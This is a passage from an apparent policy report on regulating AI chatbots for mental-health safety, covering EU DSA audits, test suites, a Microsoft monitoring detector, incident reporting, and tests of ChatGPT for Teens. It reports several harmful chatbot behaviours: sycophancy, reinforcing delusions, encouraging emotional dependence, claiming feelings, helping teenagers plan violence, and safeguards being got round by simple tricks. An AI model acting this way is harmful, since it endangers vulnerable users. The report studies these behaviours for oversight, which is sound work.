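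According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing, risk assessment and incident reporting. JCOTS said progress on social media had been slow partly because companies kept their data to themselves. It recommended that legislators act without waiting for the science, by combining immediate rules against the worst harms with compulsory reporting and a review after a year. It cited the researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that companies in several industries have used scientific uncertainty to put off accountability.

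Lawmakers can fund research while delaying regulation. For example, the SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress, would fund a four-year government study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but would also stop states from passing laws on the matters it covers.

### How an audit works

In an audit, someone outside the team that built a system checks whether the system or the company meets stated criteria. The result depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor is allowed to see and what happens after a bad report.

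The European Union has tried this on a large scale under its Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the Act.

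The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data, including data about its algorithms, as Holznagel (2025) explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and in the last two cases the auditor recommends changes. The company publishes the report without its confidential passages and says what it will do about the recommendations, which it may reject if it gives reasons. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it has to establish the breach itself.

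The word "audit" can mean very different amounts of work. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot refers users in crisis to a helpline. An auditor who reads the company's policy learns only that the policy exists. An auditor who runs a few thousand test conversations would learn how often the chatbot makes the referral in tests, and checking a sample of real conversations would show how often it fails to refer users in crisis. To find out whether anyone then called the helpline, the auditor would need information that even the company may not have. Each step costs more and needs more access, so a company that picks and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer the policy review.

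### What the European audits found

*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the KPMG-linked journal Compact, reports that all of the first 19 audits in 2024 except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, and that in 2025 the overall opinion was negative for 19 of the 21 platforms that had published their audits. These results make the auditors look strict, but one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

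Most of the failures had little to do with wellbeing. In KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, such as handling complaints. The first auditors were much more favourable about the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that most of their opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and that only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative ones. Each opinion covered a whole duty, so a platform could pass without any separate finding about its users' mental health.

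The difference probably comes from what an auditor can measure. An auditor can count the days a company takes to answer a complaint, but nobody has decided how much harm to users' wellbeing is too much. Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedure instead, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. A positive opinion on wellbeing therefore shows that a platform's paperwork is in order, but provides hardly any evidence about how its users are doing.

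Holznagel makes a similar criticism of EY's audit of Facebook. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY took its criteria from the wording of the Act and supplemented them where possible with Meta's own definitions, so Meta partly set the standard for its own audit.

The auditors were most cautious about algorithms, which matter most for wellbeing. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give any opinion or assurance about how the algorithmic systems worked, because algorithms may not always work as intended. Holznagel calls this a white flag and says that such doubts should have led EY to investigate further. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. Auditors are even less likely to vouch for a language model, whose behaviour is harder to predict than that of software that ranks videos. Their caution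 is understandable, though, because there is no written standard against which they could certify a company.

Auditors also left gaps where the Commission was already investigating. TikTok's feed raised regulators' most serious concerns, but in the first round KPMG gave no opinion on the platform's main systemic-risk duties, saying the Commission might hold evidence it had not seen. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026), although the European Commission (2026) described its finding against TikTok that month as preliminary.

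The reports did make some private benchmarks public. Holznagel notes that Facebook treats users as frequent posters of illegal material after seven violations in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. A chatbot audit could usefully reveal a similar threshold, such as how many warning signs must accumulate before a crisis message appears. The reports have also become easier to consult. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets an AI assistant search them and cite the page.

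Civil-society groups have also found the companies' risk assessments weak. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, lists faults in the first round, including too little analysis of how design affects risk and too little data on whether safeguards worked.

### ChatGPT and researchers' access to data

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to mental wellbeing. If the audits follow the timetable of the first designated platforms, the public will see ChatGPT's first audit in about spring 2028, and it may cover models that OpenAI has already replaced.

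It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, who are only some of its users. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not yet decided. If OpenAI assesses only search, its auditor could leave out most of the conversations that affect wellbeing, since a conversation about a bereavement, for example, may involve no web search. Companion chatbots with fewer than 45 million users in the EU fall outside these duties.

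The designation may matter more for outside researchers. Article 40 of the Act lets researchers vetted by a regulator request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or the measures against them. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can collect a service's publicly accessible data, but this will help little with chatbots because the conversations are private.

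With internal data, researchers could study questions that neither audits nor laboratory tests can answer. If OpenAI assigns users at random when it A/B tests a new version, researchers could compare how often each group later shows signs of distress, how long they spend talking to the chatbot and whether they come back late at night. Differences between the groups would be evidence that the new version affected those measures. The company already runs such experiments, so the extra cost would mainly be for protecting the data.

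### Standards, test suites and certificates

Auditors of chatbots would need a more specific standard than "assess risks to wellbeing". Engineers, clinicians and campaigners have written several possible standards, but nearly all of them are voluntary.

| Standard or scheme | Who wrote it | What it covers | Must companies follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7014.1 (2026) | An international engineering association | Chatbots that imitate empathy | No |
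| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Two international standards bodies | How an organisation manages its AI | No, though customers may ask for a certificate |
| Psychosis-bench (2025) | Doctors and AI researchers | Whether a model reinforces delusions | No |
| VERA-MH (2025) | Spring Health, a mental healthcare company, with clinicians | Replies to users at risk of suicide | No |
| HumaneBench (2025) | Building Humane Technology, a group of developers and researchers | Whether a chatbot respects users' attention, independence and wellbeing | No |
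| Risk ratings | Common Sense Media | Risks of AI products to children | No |
| SB 1119 audits (2026) | California's legislature | Companion chatbots' safety for children | Yes |

IEEE 7014.1 is a "recommended practice", which in IEEE's terms means that it mostly describes what designers should do. An auditor can still use it as a checklist, and a law could make it binding by referring to it. Independent bodies already inspect companies and certify under ISO/IEC 42001 that they have a system for managing their AI, with assigned responsibilities and documented risks. A certified company could still sell a chatbot that flatters people. The group behind HumaneBench has announced plans for a certificate for the products themselves.

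Clinicians' test suites test more directly for the behaviour that worries people. Psychosis-bench puts a model through simulated conversations, based on cases in the press, in which a user gradually develops a delusion. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested reinforced delusions to some degree, and that on average the models offered help in only about 40% of the turns that called for it. Larger models did no better at avoiding reinforcement. Au Yeung helped to write the test and now proposes making tests of this kind a condition of release, so he has some stake in it. But other researchers can repeat the conversations, and they should, because such suites are small and a company could train its model to pass them.

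JCOTS reports that Common Sense Media rated the main chatbots "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" for young users despite the companies' safeguards. These ratings can influence parents, but Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter laws, and it usually has to test chatbots without access to the companies' logs.

In the table, only California's SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits. The European experience suggests that such audits would be worth having if they used criteria written by someone other than the company and tested the chatbot itself. Oversight also needs staff, and JCOTS warns that state chatbot laws generally lack a technical agency to supervise audits and clarify vague terms, and that Virginia has no such agency.

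### Microsoft's detector

A yearly audit can miss an update that lasts five days, as one from OpenAI did in April 2025. Post-release monitoring is meant to detect such changes while they are happening. Microsoft researchers published one method for doing this in November 2026.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, because software cannot detect whether a conversation has harmed someone. The chatbot may claim to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions. It may ask the user to stay for its own sake, present itself as better than human company or promise to agree with the user whatever happens. It may also help the user spy on or expose someone else.

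To train the detector, the researchers provoked these behaviours in several current models and collected 47,062 replies. A language model labelled each reply for all eight behaviours, voting three times on each. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One person then checked 644 of the replies, and the model's labels matched that person's in 92.4% of cases.

A large model could judge every reply a chatbot sends, but this would be expensive. The researchers used a much cheaper program to screen replies first. It converts each reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to calculate a score for each behaviour. They set it to let doubtful cases through, so that it would miss no more than about a tenth of the replies that showed a behaviour. The large model judges only the replies that get through, and the system flags a reply only if the model also detects the behaviour.

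On human-labelled replies that the researchers had held back, 86% of the combined system's flags were correct (precision) and it caught 76% of the real cases (recall), averaged over the eight behaviours. On WildChat, a large collection of fairly ordinary conversations, it used the expensive judge about 97% less often than a system that judged everything.

The system flagged 1.5% of replies in the WildChat sample, including one in which the chatbot said it used to have an account on the gaming site Roblox. It flagged 14.9% of replies in conversations from a study of delusions, where the flags tended to come in runs. Once the chatbot had encouraged a user's attachment to it, its next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. This pattern is useful because, as Vecchione and colleagues argue, tests of single replies miss reliance that deepens over weeks. But nobody has yet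 shown that a run of flags predicts harm to the user.

The behaviours this detector covers also leave out ordinary flattery. A chatbot can praise every business plan without claiming to be conscious or making unconditional promises, so the detector might have missed OpenAI's faulty update. A company would have to add a measure of sycophancy, which is much harder to define than a claim to have a body.

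### Why rare behaviour brings mostly false alarms

A precision of 0.86 applies only when the behaviour is as common as it was in the test. Suppose a detector catches 76% of real cases, as Microsoft's did, and wrongly flags an assumed 1% of harmless replies. The table shows what happens in 100,000 replies as the behaviour becomes rarer.

| Replies that show the behaviour | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
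|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 5,700 | 925 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 760 | 990 | 43% |
| 100 | 76 | 999 | 7% |

The detector is the same in every row. The number of false alarms barely changes, because most replies are harmless in all three cases, but the detector catches far fewer real cases when the behaviour is rare. It raises about one false alarm for every six real cases it catches when the behaviour is common, but 13 for every real case when only one reply in a thousand shows it. On a service that sends a billion replies a day, a 1% error rate would mean about 10 million false alarms daily, so the company could not sensibly contact a user or a parent each time. Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge individual users or conversations.

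The same detector can still be good enough for watching the model. If *r* is the share of replies that really show the behaviour, the share that gets flagged is

0.76 × *r* + 0.01 × (1 − *r*).

When *r* is 0.1%, the detector flags 1.08% of replies. If an update made the behaviour ten times as common, the detector would flag 1.75%. Across millions of replies, the company would see that increase within hours.

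This works only while the error rate stays constant. If the false-alarm rate went from 1% to about 1.7%, the flagged share would rise by the same amount even if the behaviour had not changed. New kinds of use can cause this. When Microsoft's researchers tried their methods on conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the large model alone flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body, apparently because users and the chatbot acted out scenes and described gestures. Someone therefore has to keep checking a sample of flags by hand.

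### Reporting and counting incidents

Monitoring software cannot track what happens to users after they close the app. Their doctors and families may know, but they cannot see how the model works or what it told other people. Au Yeung and colleagues want to link these sources of information, as drug safety systems do. In Britain, patients and health professionals can report suspected side effects through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme. The scheme could be adapted to take reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots, and doctors would ask patients with new psychosis about chatbot use, much as they now ask about drugs.

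A single report proves little about cause, but reports can help investigators decide where to look, for instance when several clinics describe similar delusions soon after the same update.

Current law requires few such reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and that authorities need not combine or publish them. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, a New York law cover catastrophic events at a handful of leading developers. One person's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally qualify. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have given large chatbot operators 15 days to tell the attorney general about any death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency they knew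 to be linked to their product, but legislators sent it for study instead of passing it. Because the bill covered only links that companies knew about, it would also have given them a reason to avoid finding out, unless families and doctors could file reports too.

Without compulsory incident reporting, researchers depend largely on the news. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for learning something useful from such poor data. An analyst first sets a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as an incident and what period is covered. The analyst then estimates the number of incidents and the amount of exposure separately, since incidents can increase just because more people use the product.

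They tried the method on conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public database of news reports that appeared to contain 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. But many were duplicates or general articles about the problem, and removing these left one separate case in 2024 and three in 2025, involving four people.

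Most such conversations never reach a newspaper, so the small number doesn't mean they are rare. For a broader estimate, the researchers combined user numbers with OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models reply badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
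| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses rose by two thirds. The researchers call this trend "mitigating", but their model gives that label a probability of only 59%. The estimated improvement also depends on OpenAI's grading of its own models, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots. A bad response need not cause an injury, which partly explains the gap between four people and 4 million conversations. Missing reports also contribute, and nobody yet knows how much of the gap is due to each.

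### Captured auditors, box-ticking and private conversations

Critics say that an auditor who depends on a company for work will avoid upsetting it. The clearest example is X, whose first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on systemic risk even though the Commission was already investigating. According to Albert, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and then replaced it with BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. X was free to change auditors, and some EU rules for financial audits require companies to do so periodically. But other auditors will have noticed that X replaced the firm that criticised it.

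The remedy with the best evidence is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors hired by factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In that half, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% and the factories cut their pollution, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A regulator could assign chatbot auditors in the same way and repeat some of their test conversations. Finding auditors would be harder, since few firms can examine a large language model and many of those that can also want work from AI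 companies.

One complaint about audits is that companies and auditors learn to tick boxes. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that all eight platforms it compared had passed on the duty to let users label paid promotion, although their auditors had interpreted the duty differently and checked it with unequal rigour. Clear numerical criteria would prevent some of this. For example, a regulator could require auditors to report how often a chatbot misses signs of suicidal thinking in a fixed number of long conversations that the company has not seen. Companies would then try to improve that number and might neglect whatever it leaves out, so the regulator would have to keep changing the conversations.

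Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because researchers would learn most from the conversations people least want others to read. Akpinar and colleagues suggest analysing only the chatbot's replies, testing detectors on artificial or already public conversations, encrypting the results and deleting them after use. These measures help, but a reply often repeats what the user has confided ("I'm sorry your husband hit you"), and researchers cannot use artificial conversations to measure how the error rate has shifted among real users. Au Yeung and colleagues mention secure logs that investigators could open after a serious incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and accept that these would hold extremely sensitive material.

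A company could reduce the exposure of users' private conversations by analysing them on its own computers and giving researchers only totals, or by asking some users for permission to study theirs. Totals are hard for outsiders to verify, and people who give permission may differ from people who refuse. A teenager hiding an abusive home, or a man who believes he is being watched, would be among the least likely to agree.

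## The case for light regulation and company guardrails

Advocates of light regulation think many proposed laws would impose definite burdens on every chatbot user to prevent harms that nobody has measured. They consider this a worse trade-off than users giving up some privacy so that outside researchers could learn more about chatbots. They would let companies set most guardrails, let families choose among them, and reserve legislation for documented harms.

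Few supporters of light regulation oppose all rules. Ambrose, whose August 2026 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) sets out the position in detail, accepts that recent suicides and shootings "establish a clear need" for effective regulation. The table shows which rules Ambrose supports and opposes.

| Measure | Ambrose's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals when a child mentions suicide | For | Courts have seen real cases, and referrals show children where to get help |
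| Parental controls over time, privacy and flattery | For | Families want different things |
| Labels on paid content in replies | For | Search engines and influencers already have to label it |
| Professional standards for AI therapists | For, if no stricter than those for people | Some chatbots will probably do the job as well one day |
| Age checks for every user | Against | Adults lose privacy |
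| Bans for minors | Against | Children lose support, and many get round the ban |
| Limits on sycophancy | Against | Nobody can define it well, and users like it |
| Compulsory break reminders | Against | Streaming services can choose whether to have them |

American Action Forum's *AI Companions* similarly urges the federal government to identify the main risks and target those. ITIF's position has moved a little. Its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* counted clear disclosures among the more reasonable ideas in the 2025 state bills, but Ambrose now expects most users to click past them, as they do with cookie banners.

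### Support that people would lose

Ambrose writes that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that stigma and cost keep others from seeking care. A chatbot is free or cheap and is available at any hour. The American Action Forum cites research in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness nearly as much as talking to another person did. Sunstein's objection applies here too, because a restriction on chatbots might hurt many of these people.

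The argument is strongest for users who have no other source of help, but neither group estimates how many there are. In the British poll for Mental Health UK, only 24% of those who used a chatbot for their mental health gave long waits for other help as a reason. A shortage of care also shows that people need help, but not that a chatbot provides it. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers' mental health support. It found that they handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but often failed to recognise other conditions. Such chatbots may still be better than no help, but testing their replies cannot settle that.

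### The cost of proving one's age

A company cannot treat children differently until it knows which users are children, so a rule about minors also means checking the ages of adults. It can ask for a birth date, which anyone can falsify. It can demand an identity document, which is more accurate but reveals the user's name and excludes adults who have no such document. Or it can estimate age from a face or behaviour. EFF objects that identity checks collect more information than necessary and that estimates inevitably make mistakes.

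Even if these mistakes are rare, they affect many people, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them were adults and the software mistook 1% of those adults for teenagers (both figures are assumptions), 9 million people would have to prove their age or accept a version made for children.

Proving one's age also carries a security risk. In a letter to a Senate committee in August 2026, EFF (2026) pointed to a data breach at the chat service Discord and the hacking of an age verification company. Users can't change their face after a scan of it is stolen, as they could a password. The loss of anonymity may also deter the people who most need a private conversation, such as a woman asking whether her husband's behaviour counts as abuse.

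A law can push companies to check users' ages without requiring them to. One section of the KIDS Act, a package of bills the House passed in June 2026, says age verification is not required. But Mullin (2026), in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*, points out that the same section imposes duties that depend on knowing whether a user is under 17. The SAFE BOTs Act, another part of the package, restricts some chatbot features if a service "should have known" that a user was a minor. A small company that cannot afford a lawsuit may well check everyone's age.

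Opponents of age checks disagree about parental controls. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill from April 2026, would require family accounts that let parents oversee their children's chatbot use. Ambrose likes its emphasis on parents but objects to making companies keep logs of children's conversations, because some teenagers who cannot safely ask about their sexuality at home ask a chatbot instead. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) rejects the whole approach as a federal prescription for how to raise teenagers.

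Ambrose's alternative is a "child flag". A parent would mark a phone or tablet as a child's, and apps with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block that material. Adult users would not have to do anything or reveal any information. However, the flag protects only children whose parents set it, and parents are often unaware of what their children use. According to Torney (2025), testifying to the Senate for Common Sense Media, seven in ten teenagers reported using chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew. A flag for the whole device helps because parents don't need to know about each app.

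Privacy is a strong reason not to demand identity documents from everyone who wants to use a chatbot, but that objection doesn't apply to protections that cover users of every age. New York requires crisis referrals for adults and children alike, so a company can comply without knowing its users' ages.

### Social media rules and the state patchwork

Ambrose objects to rules copied from social media partly because of their definitions. By Ambrose's reading, the original CHAT Act, a Senate bill aimed at companion chatbots, would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and even Siri. In July 2026 its sponsor introduced a version with separate tiers. Narrower definitions exclude shopping assistants, but they can also exclude the general-purpose assistants most people turn to for support.

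One difference between social media and chatbots weakens the case for light regulation. Facebook's users write their own posts, while OpenAI trains the model that writes ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI therefore has more influence than Facebook over what a child reads, even if it cannot predict each sentence.

Ambrose is least convincing on sycophancy. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and concludes that removing sycophancy would take away much of what attracts people to chatbots. But if users prefer flattery that misleads them, companies competing for users will gain by offering it, and users' choices cannot be relied on to correct it. Ambrose makes a better point about the drafting of New York's S 9051, which refers to outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy". Two inspectors could easily disagree about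 whether a warm reply does so.

The American Action Forum worries that differing state laws will fragment the market and raise costs. It counted 337 companion apps earning revenue worldwide, with combined mobile revenue of $82 million in the first half of 2025. That averages about $240,000 per app, so paying lawyers to study dozens of statutes would be a serious expense.

Ambrose counted nearly 100 bills, many of which will never become law. A company can often comply with several states' laws by following the strictest, as with crisis protocols, but not when the laws conflict. A single federal law would end the patchwork of state laws whether it was strict or lenient, so the complaint is more about who should legislate than about how strict the rules should be.

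### Days against years

OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update four days after releasing it, whereas California's SB 243 took effect about eleven months after it was introduced. Congress has been considering the GUARD Act since October 2025. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* warns that writing family accounts and their settings into law would fix product design as it stood when the law passed.

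This is a good argument against statutes that prescribe features, but a weaker one against a law that requires a result, such as a maximum rate of missed crises, and lets companies choose the method. Companies can also weaken a safeguard as quickly as they add one. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and reports that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety promises they made to the White House in 2023.

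### What the companies have done

OpenAI has built more protections than any US law in force specifically requires. In 2025, more than 170 clinicians helped it improve how ChatGPT responds to distress, including by writing ideal answers and grading the chatbot's replies. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September and age prediction in January 2026. The prediction software uses signals such as account age, hours of use and topics discussed, and an adult it misclassifies can verify their age.

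OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) describes protections that apply when the company believes a user is between 13 and 17. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when the app is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders. OpenAI also began publishing test results for under-18s.

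Other companies chose different guardrails. Anthropic limits Claude to adults and displays crisis resources when its software detects a risk of suicide. Ambrose reports that Meta requires a parent's approval before teenagers can talk to its AI characters. Google offers versions of Gemini for teenagers and for children under 13. However, Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both "High Risk" and said they appeared to be the adult product with extra safety features.

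Guardrails also work better at some companies than at others. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in late 2025 by posing as teenagers planning violence. Eight were willing to help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the plans, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A careful company protects only its own users, and a teenager who dislikes its limits can switch to another company's chatbot.

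### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s on 7 October 2026 and urged OpenAI to keep them off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the group's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, explains the method. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered mostly to teenagers, about half before the August launch and half after it. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows what ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts contained.

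| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The last two rows should be read together because the institute counts a reply as a miss if it names no hotline, professional or medical resource, even if it tells the teenager to talk to a parent. ChatGPT missed 26% of warranted referrals by this measure, but it left out a trusted adult in only 6% of replies. The fall in the referral rate from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, especially since they dropped from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed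 the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be the cause.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, generally did not help with self-harm or disordered eating, and gave advice that the clinical reviewers often considered sound. The institute bases its rating on the severity and likelihood of each harm rather than averaging successes and failures, and it treats a detection rate below 95% on certain severe harms as disqualifying. ChatGPT fell below that rate on three of five. The 95% threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk that no experiment could prove right.

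OpenAI disputes the findings on parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute says that OpenAI put the delay at about three hours, and that some of the test accounts had been linked for longer and others for less. It does not say how many were in each group, so the dispute remains unresolved. OpenAI updated its help page to mention the delay only after seeing the draft, so parents who linked an account before then had no obvious way to know that the alerts were not yet working.

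OpenAI has a stronger reply on age prediction. For seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and repeatedly said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. The company told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, so a seven-day test could not show that the system had failed, though it found that a child can spend a week without the full protections after telling the chatbot her age.

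OpenAI also told Fried that its larger data set showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s. That and the institute's result could both be true, because the total would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or if it showed hotlines to people who did not need them. The testers found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that called for none. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT makes a referral when one is warranted.

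A second group reported worse results in November. It found 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). That account summarises a press release and does not explain how the group chose its prompts, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary child would get such a reply.

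Common Sense Media's remedy is also questionable, because teenagers barred from ChatGPT could turn to Grok, which the group judged unsafe for teenagers in January (Common Sense Media, 2026), or to Meta AI, which it said no teenager should use.

### Engagement, revenue and who pays the critics

A company that earns money when people keep using its chatbot has a reason to avoid guardrails that make them leave. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving "re-engagement and user retention". The strength of this incentive depends on how the company makes money. A firm that sells flat-rate subscriptions wants customers to renew, but it gains nothing directly from extra messages and has to pay to compute each reply. A firm that sells advertising may earn more from each extra hour of use.

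In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT interrupted a conversation about symptoms of psychosis to ask which of two replies the tester preferred. It also asked for an App Store rating an hour into a conversation about disordered eating. OpenAI probably did not intend to survey people in crisis, but someone has to think to turn such requests off in these conversations.

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, since parents can cancel accounts and injured users can sue. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raine family sued it. But companies adopted many of their voluntary guardrails while lawsuits and legislation were pending, so these guardrails are poor evidence of what companies would do without legal pressure.

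The critics and defenders have financial interests of their own. ITIF's donors have included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which would benefit from lighter rules. EFF relies largely on individual donors. On the other side, ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it rates. OpenAI evidently did not get a good rating despite that funding. Readers can check Ambrose's reasoning and the institute's test conditions regardless of who paid for them, but it is harder to see which questions a funded group chose not to ask.

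### When a lack of proof counts

Ambrose argues that no research shows chatbots doing harm on the scale of alcohol or tobacco, and that "addiction" is not a medically accurate term for heavy use. Staff at the Virginia Division of Legislative Services partly agree. Their *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although a growing body of research finds that chatbot use and such harm are correlated. The staff attribute the shortage of causal evidence to the newness of the technology and the number of factors involved.

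How far this should reassure a regulator depends on whether the research so far would have found the harm if it existed. Let *d* be the chance that it would have, and *f* the chance that it would have reported harm where there was none. If researchers have looked and found nothing, then

new odds of harm = old odds × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*).

The regulator in the earlier example thought there was a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a companion chatbot harmed teenagers. Let *f* be 5%. Finding nothing in large, long trials with an 80% chance of detecting the harm would cut that estimate to about 5%. Finding nothing in a few small surveys with a 10% chance of detecting it would cut the estimate only to 19%. The threshold for restriction in that example was 16%, so a restriction would still be justified after the surveys but not after the trials.

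For rare and serious harm, chatbots are closer to the second case. Outsiders have no logs, no base rate and few long studies, so they would probably have missed a moderate increase in suicides or psychosis. Ambrose relies partly on research into social media, which scientists have studied for much longer. But Ambrose also calls the two technologies "vastly different", and if so, reassuring results about one are weak evidence about the other.

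The claim that ChatGPT readily engages in explicit sexual roleplay with teenagers is easier to check than some, because anyone can try it. Common Sense Media's testers tried and did not succeed. That is evidence against the claim, at least for the version and prompts they used, and a legislator should want a good reason before adding a rule against such roleplay.

Thin evidence weakens claims of benefit too. Neither the loneliness studies that the American Action Forum cites nor the lawsuits can show how many people a ban would leave worse off or how many it would save. With so little evidence, a regulator has more reason to require cheap, reversible measures than to impose a lasting ban, and a strong reason to demand data. Ambrose wants Congress to fund more research, but money alone will not give researchers access to conversations that companies do not share. OpenAI could settle much of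 its argument with Common Sense Media by publishing how many teenagers' conversations its software flagged, how many parents it alerted and how long each alert took.

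## How much harm and benefit do these systems cause?

Counts of flags and parental alerts would show how ChatGPT behaves towards teenagers, but not whether using it leaves them better or worse off. To find that out, researchers have to compare users with similar people who had a different chatbot or none. The most reliable way is to assign people to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance when the trial begins.

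Trials in adults have so far found small effects on loneliness and relationships and hardly any on mood. Chatbots designed for therapy have done more good, at least compared with a waiting list. No trial has been nearly large enough to measure effects on suicide or psychosis, so the evidence on those comes from chat logs, case reports and surveys, which cannot establish what caused them.

### Trials that compared chatbots

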